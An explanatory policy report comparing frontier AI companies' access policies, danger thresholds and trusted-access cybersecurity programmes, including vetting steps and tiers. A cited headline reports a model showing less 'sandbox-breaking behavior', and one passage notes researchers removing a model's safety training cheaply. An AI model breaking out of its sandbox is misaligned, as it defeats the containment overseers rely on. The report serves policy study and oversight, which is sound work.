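# Comparing AI companies' access policies: why governments struggle, and what a common reporting language could look like

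## What is an AI access policy, and who in government needs to compare them?

An AI access policy is a company's set of rules on who may use which of its AI models, with which abilities, and after which checks. The rules matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most of these are large language models, which companies train on enormous quantities of text and which can write prose, write and run software, and work through long technical tasks with little help. Some of these skills can be used to harm as well as to help. For example, a model that can help a hospital find and fix a security flaw in its software can also help an attacker find that flaw and break in.

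By mid-2026, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI were both offering some of their strongest cybersecurity capabilities only to customers they had vetted. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, published that June, described organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months for access, with the companies deciding who qualified. Governments now have to compare these arrangements, which each company describes in its own words.

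Customers rarely use the bare model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, distinguishes the model (the trained network itself) from the system built around it, with an interface, safety filters and a particular setting for its use. One model can be used in many systems, each with different risks.

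### Four ways to release a model

A company can keep a model for its own staff, offer it to vetted users, run it as a public service, or publish its weights (the files of numbers that make up the trained network) for anyone to download. These are release conditions, and several can apply to the same model at once.

Internal use is the easiest to overlook. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out that this estimate concerned a model used inside the company, not the one Anthropic had just released. Before that release, METR had tested a third model, an early relative of the released one that was stronger at AI research than what customers got. The three were reasonably close in ability, but a finding about one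 does not automatically apply to the others.

The idea that release is a range between secret and free to all comes from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through a website or app, access through a programming interface (an API, which lets a customer's own software call the model), downloadable, and fully open, which means that the training data and code are public too. Whether to admit everyone or only a chosen group is a separate decision in this scheme. A company can restrict who uses a hosted model or who downloads one, but restrictions on downloads are weak because anyone who has the file can pass it on. Stability AI meant to release its image generator Stable Diffusion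 in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, supplied the idea of the controlled interface in *Structured Access* (2022). Under structured access, people can use an AI system without getting the system itself. This relies on two sorts of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, through either technical measures or administrative rules. For example, a company that does not want its language model diagnosing patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet users and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining or copying the model to escape the use controls. Both sorts are far easier to apply when the model stays on the company's own servers, where the company can also later withdraw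 an ability that turns out to be harmful.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a company can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a user, and shut the model down. If the company releases the model's weights openly, it can do none of these to a copy on somebody else's machine. Safety tests also lose much of their value, because they are run on the version the company published and provide little information about altered versions. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. They acknowledge that open weights have benefits, including private use and independent auditing, and would keep those benefits for less capable models.

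Solaiman warned that gated access leaves critical decisions with the company that built the model and so adds to its power. Shevlane had anticipated this objection and replied that other bodies could make the decisions about access, or that governments could regulate them. That reply works only if governments can tell what the decisions are.

### One model under two names

Capability gating means restricting a model, or some of its abilities, to users who meet set conditions. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) presented two products with the same underlying model and the same price. Everyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with a beneficial purpose in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards in those fields.

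The gate is a set of classifiers, programs that screen what passes between the user and the model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks and high-risk security work, such as writing code that exploits a flaw. An older model then answers instead, with Claude Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 handling biology. Someone who asks Fable to tidy up a spreadsheet program and then asks it for an exploit may therefore get answers from two different models.

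Businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses, even if they have never joined the vetting programme for security work. Who may use Mythos 5.2 therefore depends on whether access is direct or through a product. The number of blocks can also change between versions. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, but said the safeguards were as robust as before. A comparison that was right in September could be wrong by mid-November, even though the name "Fable" and the outline of the arrangement had stayed the same.

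### Where the rules are

Readers have to piece together a company's access policy from four kinds of document. Anthropic's documents are the example here because they are long and fairly explicit.

A safety framework explains which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what the company will do if it finds them. Anthropic (2026) describes its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. The main chapters of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and their external review, and governance. The policy commits Anthropic to testing models against capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Companies word their thresholds differently, which causes problems discussed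 in a separate section. A safety framework describes how a company intends to make its decisions, but none of the main chapters in Anthropic's policy is about which customers may have which models.

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, runs to more than 200 pages. In it, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but it generally took figures for other developers' models from those developers' publications or from public leaderboards.

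Even a careful card can leave a reader unsure which model is being tested. Anthropic's summary describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model with "more permissive safeguards", but a few pages later the card says it "has no safeguards". Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version for testing, which has no safeguards either. The card does mark which configuration each test used, but an official who wants to know what safeguards limit a vetted customer's use of the model's full abilities will find two different answers. On how customers become vetted, the card mostly refers readers to the company's verification programmes.

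Anthropic's usage policy lists the uses it forbids to customers and the conditions it attaches to high-risk uses. It does not describe how capable a model is or which lawful requests the classifiers will block. Anthropic explained how the policy relates to the classifiers on a support page that predates the current programme. Ransomware development, which has almost no honest purpose, stayed blocked, and customers could not get an exception through the programme's self-service application. Exploiting vulnerabilities, which defenders do as well as attackers, was blocked by default, but defenders could apply for an exception. The classifiers can therefore block a use that the policy permits. Anthropic tells users of its generally available models that they can review code and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis.

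The exception itself is set out in the terms of a trusted access programme, a scheme that gives vetted people or organisations a stronger or less restricted model than the public gets. These terms can change from one model to the next. According to an update dated 6 October 2026 on the support page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the programme now has three tiers, whereas it had offered a single level of access to four models. The page is the most practical of the four documents, covering who can join, how to apply and how to switch the access on. An official who had read only the other three would have missed the move to three tiers.

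### Three public readers

A regulator asks whether a company met its duties, including whether it assessed the risks and reported the information it was required to. Anthropic has another document for regulators, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Depending on the law, a company can comply even if its model is quite dangerous, or fail to comply by not filing a required report about a harmless one.

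A government evaluator needs to find out whether a model is dangerous. In Britain this is the job of the AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. The government narrowed the center's remit towards national security in 2025. Help Net Security reported that the British institute was among the outside bodies that tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. An evaluator needs to examine that model both with and without safeguards, because Fable's refusals show how well the safeguards work but hide what the model could do without them. Evaluator access, which determines what an evaluator may see, differs from anything a customer gets. It can range from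 sending questions and reading the replies to inspecting the weights and the training data.

An agency buying a model asks what it may use the model for. Suppose a ministry's security team wants to take apart malware found on its own network. A generally available model's classifiers may interrupt the work, so the team would have to apply to the Cyber Verification Program. If it wants Mythos 5.2, it must also consider a condition unrelated to hacking. According to the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company requires customer data to be retained for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. Anthropic plans an alternative that keeps the data in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is available, it exempts some customers in the programme who already had an agreement that Anthropic would keep none of their data. For a ministry with strict rules about its files, the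 retention requirement could decide the purchase before anyone looks at test scores.

To a regulator, the CB-1 finding is evidence that Anthropic assessed chemical and biological risk. An evaluator will treat it as a claim to check, because the company ran most of the tests itself. A public health laboratory choosing software can do almost nothing with it. The laboratory needs to know that the public version blocks most biology research tasks and that its scientists can apply for more access through a separate programme. That information is easy to find, but it is on pages that a regulator checking compliance might have no reason to open.

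Comparing models from different companies adds a different kind of difficulty, as the benchmark table on Anthropic's Mythos page shows. On a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scores 61%. The Opus score is for a version without safeguards, and a note under the table says each laboratory's scores are based on different tasks, so the 15-point gap between Mythos and OpenAI's model does not measure a difference in skill. On a coding test in the same table, Fable 5.2 was run at very high effort (how much computing the model may spend on an answer), while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was run at medium effort. Even two releases of one model can differ slightly. Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene.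 Anthropic discloses each of these mismatches, but a government could not correct for them from the table alone. To compare two companies' models, it would need results for the same tasks, measured in the same way and under the same release condition.

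## Why do two companies' danger thresholds not line up?

Even if every company ran the same tests, a government would still need to know which results count as dangerous. Each company decides that in its own safety framework, and two companies can use the same word for different things. OpenAI calls the higher of its two levels "Critical", while Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses "critical" for its main threshold in each field. In cybersecurity, Google's critical threshold describes roughly the same harm as OpenAI's lower level, "High", according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). An official who matched the two by name would place Google's threshold one level too high on OpenAI's scale.

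### The thresholds in force

The table paraphrases the cyber and biological thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2; Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published in April; and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4. Uplift is how much a model improves someone's ability to do harm, compared with a stated baseline. A zero-day exploit is a way of attacking a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

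| Company and level | Cyber | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, including by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws | The model gives people with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
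| OpenAI, Critical | With tools but no human help, the model finds flaws and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems; or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, connected to equipment, it completes the making of a biological threat without human involvement |
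| Google DeepMind, tracked capability level | None | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources creates a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Uplift with high-impact attacks is enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | None | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
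| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | None | The model can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to design and use a new weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19 |

The columns don't show some differences in scope. Google's "biological" thresholds also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Anthropic's cover chemical and biological ones. Google added its tracked level only in April 2026, to cover risks below its critical level.

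Anthropic's cyber cells are empty because version 3.0 of its policy dropped the category in February 2026. Version 2.2, from 2025, had described a worrying cyber ability (greatly enhancing or automating sophisticated destructive attacks) but left the exact threshold and the safeguards undecided, and version 3.0 settled neither. As Anterola and colleagues note, Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities, but its policy no longer contains a commitment that a result could trigger. The company does grade cyber risk in its separate legal-compliance framework.

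Other developers leave larger gaps. METR looked at twelve published safety policies in 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine of them.

### What a model can do and what would follow

OpenAI bases its cyber thresholds on what a model can do, whereas Google bases its threshold on how much harm would follow. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's critical level, even if both companies run the same tests and believe the results.

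Suppose a model can break into a reasonably well-defended company network on its own. That is enough for High under OpenAI's wording. Applying Google's wording requires estimating how many attacks would follow, how often they would succeed and how much damage each would do. If criminals made 1,000 extra attempts a year, succeeded in 2% of them and did $500,000 of damage each time, the extra harm would be $10 million a year. With 100,000 attempts it would be $1 billion, even though the model's ability is the same.

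Better defences would also lower the figure. Google DeepMind gives automated cyber defence as one reason it recommends only moderately strict security for the weights of a model that reaches its cyber threshold.

Expected harm is closer than ability to what a government cares about, because an ability causes harm only when someone uses it, but expected harm is much harder to check. A company can quickly demonstrate an ability to an outside tester, but it can only estimate how many criminals will take up a new tool. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on expected harm, but they had to supply their own illustrative attack volumes and success rates for their cyber calculation.

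### Help compared with what?

To say that a model helps an attacker, a company has to decide what the attacker would have had without it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic chose different baselines for biology. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's High level, which compares the model with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google uses a world without generative AI, in a footnote that covers all its misuse thresholds. A footnote to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

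The choice of baseline can change the measured uplift a good deal. Suppose a laboratory gives the same planning tasks to four groups of 100 biology students. Ten students succeed with only the tools of 2021, 14 with everything available today except generative AI, 25 with the best models of 2023, and 40 with the new model. The new model's uplift is 30 students on OpenAI's baseline, 26 on Google's and 15 on Anthropic's. These numbers are invented, but one would expect this order, because the chatbots of 2023 could already explain some biology.

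Google's baseline looks almost the same as OpenAI's, but the difference between them will grow. Read literally, Google's baseline excludes only generative AI, so it includes biology published since 2021. A recipe published in a journal in 2024 would count towards Google's baseline but not OpenAI's.

OpenAI states no baseline for cybersecurity. Its High level refers to "existing bottlenecks" without a date. If other AI tools have already removed a bottleneck, a company could argue that its new model doesn't remove it, and rate the model lower than it would have two years earlier.

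### Who is the attacker?

A model may make an expert ten times faster without helping a beginner at all. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe a beginner in their lower biological thresholds, in nearly the same terms. OpenAI's beginner has a basic *relevant* technical background, while Anthropic's has a basic technical background such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A physics graduate meets Anthropic's description but perhaps not OpenAI's, so the companies could recruit different people for what sounds like the same experiment.

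Google describes attackers by their resources, not their skill. A virologist working alone in a garage, for example, has little money but a great deal of skill. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a team with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. To reach that threshold, the model has to replace a kind of specialist of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world.

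OpenAI's and Google's cyber thresholds don't specify an attacker, but some other companies' do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), collected the wording of eight developers' cyber thresholds. Amazon's describes someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Microsoft's High level covers people of low to medium skill, and its Critical level adds well-resourced experts. Magic, a small AI company, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing.

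Jackson and colleagues classed Google among the companies concerned with highly skilled attackers, but Google's one-sentence cyber threshold mentions no skill level, so two careful readers could easily disagree about it. Jackson and colleagues also warn that a company can underestimate a model if its tests don't properly account for what an expert could do with it.

### Private tests and computing budgets

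None of the thresholds in the table comes with a test and a pass mark. The companies choose the tests and often design them. As Anterola and colleagues say, this makes it difficult for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an "alert threshold" some way below each critical level. It can base an alert on test results, experts' opinions and other information. If a model reaches the alert threshold but Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold.

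Anthropic used to name its tests in advance but stopped in October 2024. It explained that its best tests were changing too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Since then it has made a case from whatever evidence it has. Under OpenAI's 2023 draft framework, a model might count as high-risk for cyber work if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks. The current version leaves out that number, and Jackson and colleagues could find no explanation for its removal.

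Test results also depend on how hard the company tries to draw out a model's abilities. A model usually does better with more computing time, software that lets it use tools, or several attempts at the same task. Google DeepMind says it seeks to apply "appropriate" amounts of each. Anthropic's first policy was more precise and included using 1% of computing to draw out a model's abilities, but in 2024 the company replaced that rule with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from attackers. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and taking the best answer, but it thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

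Two companies can test the same model and get different results because they allow different numbers of attempts. If a model succeeds at an attack one time in five, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A company that allows one attempt will therefore probably record a failure, while one that allows ten will probably record a success. Which test is fairer depends on whether a real attacker could pay for ten attempts and whether the victim would notice the first nine. If a published threshold doesn't specify the number of attempts, the tester has to choose it.

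### When a company cannot rule it out

Sometimes tests do not establish whether a model has reached a danger threshold, and the company acts as though it has. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had earlier rated its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The Astra evaluations were preliminary and only a few days old. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to everything the model did as an agent, including in training.

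In September, when OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, the *Safety overview* described it more firmly, as the company's first model to reach the Critical level. Within about two months, the meaning of "Critical" had changed from a doubt to a finding. The precautions made sense in both cases, but a regulator counting dangerous models would want to know which was meant.

Anthropic's biological findings have the same problem. According to *Section 2* of an online digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company judged in April that this model had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article, reported that for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model in this way. Anthropic then judged that Mythos 5.1 did have the ability, as described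 earlier. The evidence was probably ambiguous throughout and Anthropic described it in different ways, but someone reading the three findings in order might think that Mythos 5 was weaker than Mythos Preview.

Precaution also distorts comparisons between companies. If two companies have equally capable models and equally inconclusive test results, one might report that its model may be over the threshold, while the other reports that its model has not been shown to be over it. A simple ranking would then make the more cautious company's model look more dangerous.

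### Two models in April 2026

Two models released in April 2026 show how little a government may learn about access from a published threshold. Both attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in 2 of 10 runs, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10.

Small differences in reliability grow along a chain like this, because every step has to succeed. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model had one try at each, it would need a success rate of about 95% per step to finish a fifth of the runs, and about 98.4% to finish three fifths. With only ten runs each, two equally good models would also produce a gap at least this wide about one time in six by chance. Mythos Preview was probably the better attacker, but we can't conclude from these results that it was three times as good.

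A 2026 study by Folkerts and colleagues used a 32-step simulated cyber range. Anterola and colleagues consider it the best public stand-in for the abilities that the cyber thresholds describe, but they note that it does not directly estimate how often real crimes would succeed.

OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity and put it on general release with safeguards. Anthropic had no cybersecurity category for Mythos Preview, because it had dropped cyber from its policy two months earlier, yet it kept the model off general release and gave it to selected organisations through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Anyone who had read only the two companies' safety frameworks would have expected OpenAI to be stricter about access.

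One pair of models cannot prove that thresholds never affect access, and Anthropic's plan for models that reach its known-weapons threshold does include classifiers and special access for trusted users. But OpenAI's September release of GPT-6 Astra supports the same conclusion as the April case. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, its highest level, and in the same announcement called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. The release was wider than the one Anthropic had given a model with no cyber label. OpenAI did hold back part of Astra's ability. It had explained before the launch that a group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity functions first, and that a programme called Daybreak Blue would then widen access for defenders.

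### Two thresholds in sequence

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies, had described the likely reason a year earlier. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), developers typically use two sorts of threshold, one after the other. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company released the model without further safeguards. The thresholds in the table are of this sort. Once a model crosses one, the company applies an acceptable deployment threshold, which is its test of whether the safeguards have made the remaining risk low enough for release. (There is a similar test for whether to continue training.)

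Under Google's framework, for example, when a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks, Google develops safeguards, tests them and writes a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. A governance body inside the company then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will get the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what competitors already offer. It could therefore approve a release to a few hundred vetted security teams but reject a public release of the same model.

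So access depends mostly on the second decision, for which the companies publish a list of considerations but no threshold. OpenAI's High rating meant that GPT-5.5 needed stronger safeguards, but it didn't determine how many people could use the model with those safeguards in place. Anthropic had no cyber capability threshold to trigger its decision about Mythos Preview.

The baseline problem returns at this second stage and is more troublesome here. The Forum contrasts two approaches. A company can fix its standard at a certain date, such as 2023, or it can look at marginal risk, meaning what its own model adds to existing risk, including the risk from competitors' models. The Forum sees drawbacks in both. A fixed standard could hold back a careful company while careless ones carry on, and threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. Marginal comparisons allow what the Forum calls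 "risk creep". If each new model makes a successful attack 10% more likely than the previous model did, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the chance is about 2.6 times what it was.

Jackson and colleagues' main complaint about baselines is that most safety frameworks compare a new model with the current state of the art in AI, when they should compare it with what people can do unaided or with tools other than AI. Companies may then treat growing danger as ordinary progress and gradually accept risks they would have rejected at the start.

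This complaint is overstated for the capability thresholds in the table. To avoid the problem, OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for biology, Google excludes generative AI from its baseline, and Anthropic compares against 2023 models. The complaint fits Microsoft and Meta better. Microsoft measures uplift over currently available tools, including open-weight models, and Meta looks for "net new" outcomes, meaning ones nobody could have achieved with existing tools or other frontier models.

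At the second stage, though, it applies to all three. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. Google may count a competitor's weakly protected model as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. Anthropic also permits this argument, but if it plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report that makes it. These conditions slow risk creep but would not stop it if several companies each used the others' releases to justify their own.

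Jackson and colleagues would replace yes-or-no thresholds with probabilities, using a Bayesian network. In this diagram, each point stands for something uncertain, such as whether an AI-written attack is of expert quality, and each arrow shows how one uncertain thing changes the odds of another. Analysts set starting probabilities from crime data, test results and expert opinion. These give the baseline risk, which anyone can inspect. When a new model does better in a test, analysts enter the result and the connected probabilities are updated. They tested the method on phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away passwords or money. They admit that data on AI-assisted attacks may be sparse, so governments would be comparing experts' guesses where data is missing, though they could at least see those guesses.

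### The case for judgement

The companies have a serious reason for not reducing their danger thresholds to a number. They have tried firmer lines and found them hard to apply. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it reported that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

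Anthropic gave biology as an example. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing these tests is also weak evidence that the risk is high, because answering questions about a pathogen is very different from growing one. Anthropic therefore supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended. In such cases the company put the safeguards in place anyway, but it conceded that its own doubts were a weak argument for asking other companies to do the same.

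Anthropic then rewrote the threshold for novel weapons in May. Under the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model met the threshold if it could significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now the model has to be able to replace a rare expert, which is harder than helping, but damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough. The threshold is harder to meet in one respect and easier in another, so it can't simply be called higher or lower. Findings about novel weapons from April and September therefore use different criteria, even though they concern the same row of Anthropic's policy.

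Putting a number in the threshold does not remove the difficulty. In February, Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was the point at which a model could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers, and in April the company explained that it meant progress. By July it also had to address the case where AI greatly sped up research but other things slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count. The threshold had gone through three versions in five months, and Anthropic noted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

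Google DeepMind similarly says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science of assessing these risks is still developing. Flexibility may also improve safety, since a company that commits to a fixed test may miss a danger the test was not designed to find. Anthropic warned of this when it stopped naming its tests in advance.

Jackson and colleagues object to words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant", which a company can interpret more generously as its models improve. Anterola and colleagues worry that if outsiders cannot compare or check the thresholds, a company with weak ones can claim the same commitments as its rivals while releasing models sooner, and the rivals will feel pressure to follow. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would like third parties to decide which safety arguments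 are adequate.

The case for judgement is strongest where the evidence is unclear, as it was for biology. The need for judgement is a much weaker reason to leave out the baseline, the assumed attacker or the computing budget, because a company can state these without waiting for better science. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold already specifies the team's budget, its members' training, roughly how many experts the model would have to replace and the year of the AI models used for comparison. Most of this is in footnotes, and Anthropic still has to judge whether a particular model meets the threshold, but an outside evaluator could at least set up the same comparison.

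## How do companies decide who gets restricted capabilities?

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced, a week apart, a model with strong hacking skills that the general public would not get. Both companies said their models were for trusted defenders. OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic was admitting only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

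These figures count different things, so the large gap between them doesn't show that OpenAI is more generous. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), everyone who passed its checks would get existing models with fewer refusals. The new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, went at first to a smaller group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and the announcement didn't include the size of that group. Anthropic's 40 were organisations with access to its strongest model. If each of them let 75 employees use the model, 3,000 people would have access.

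Even the figure of 40 organisations is slightly low. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentioned over 40 other organisations, for a total of more than 50.

### From a pilot to tiers

OpenAI had started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explained why the company checks people as well as requests. "Find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer who wants to fix a product or from someone planning to attack it, and a filter that checks only the wording has to allow both requests or refuse both.

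Individuals could pass an automated identity check to get fewer refusals, while teams that needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only scheme. The April expansion added higher tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.4-Cyber's successor in May. In August, OpenAI added two more tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

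Anthropic initially chose most of the organisations that got access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used that flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Under Project Glasswing, companies that make widely used software would use the model to look for such flaws before attackers had similar tools, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits.

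In June, Anthropic gave 150 more organisations in 15 countries access to its Mythos model, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The company declined to name the new organisations. In October, it opened its Mythos models to applicants through the Cyber Verification Program and moved the Glasswing members into that programme's highest tier. It added Mythos 5.2 to the programme in November.

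### From application to approval

Suppose a small firm that does penetration testing (breaking into clients' networks with their permission and reporting the weaknesses) wants Anthropic's middle tier, Red Team Access. The owner of the firm's account submits one application for the whole firm, with a government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and the firm's legal name, address and registration number.

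The firm then has to show that it does this work. An established company needs only one proof, such as accreditation from CREST, which certifies security testers. According to Anthropic, a smaller firm without such a proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised qualifications, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. It must also attest that it runs background checks and uses logins that resist phishing.

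Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand is slowing reviews. A firm that already qualifies for the lowest tier, Defense Access, gets that tier while it waits. After approval, an administrator assigns the access to a workspace and adds up to 75 people from the testing team. If the firm exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back to 75 people or fewer.

Our firm still can't use the model on a client's network. Its approval covers work on the firm's own systems, and Anthropic treats work for clients as "external use", which needs separate approval for each service. The client may receive a finished report that the firm's staff have reviewed, but may not send instructions to the model or see its raw output.

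A firm's administrator applies to OpenAI for Daybreak Red and describes the firm's security skills and planned work. OpenAI also checks a government ID and basic business details. If OpenAI approves the firm, an administrator switches on access for particular staff or projects. Daybreak is off by default, so a tester must turn it on for each request or the ordinary refusals apply. The strongest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval.

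OpenAI also restricts the programme to "internal use", but seems to mean something different by it than Anthropic does. OpenAI lets a firm's approved staff test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but forbids the firm from passing the access on to customers. So the test of a client's network, which Anthropic calls external, would apparently count as internal at OpenAI. An agency that hires testing firms would be misled if it asked each one only whether it had approval for internal use.

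### The programmes side by side

The table compares the two cyber programmes as they stood in late 2026.

| | OpenAI: Daybreak | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | People and organisations for Blue; organisations only for Red | People and organisations for Defense Access; organisations only for Red Team Access and Specialized Access |
| User limits | None given on the programme page | No default limit for Defense Access; 75 users for Red Team Access; 25 for Specialized Access |
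| Identity | Identity check and a physical security key for individuals; a separate review for organisations | Government photo ID, plus business details for organisations |
| Permitted work | Authorised defensive work, with advanced security assessments in Red | Defensive work in the lowest tier, offensive testing in the middle one, offensive testing of critical infrastructure in the highest |
| Fewer refusals on | A list of models that depends on the tier | Recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models in every tier, to a degree that depends on the tier |
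| Data retention | Separate from approval, which does not bring zero retention | Required, with exemptions for some organisations |
| Use for customers | No; a separate partner programme exists | Needs separate approval |
| Removal | At OpenAI's sole discretion under the organisation terms | At Anthropic's sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies |
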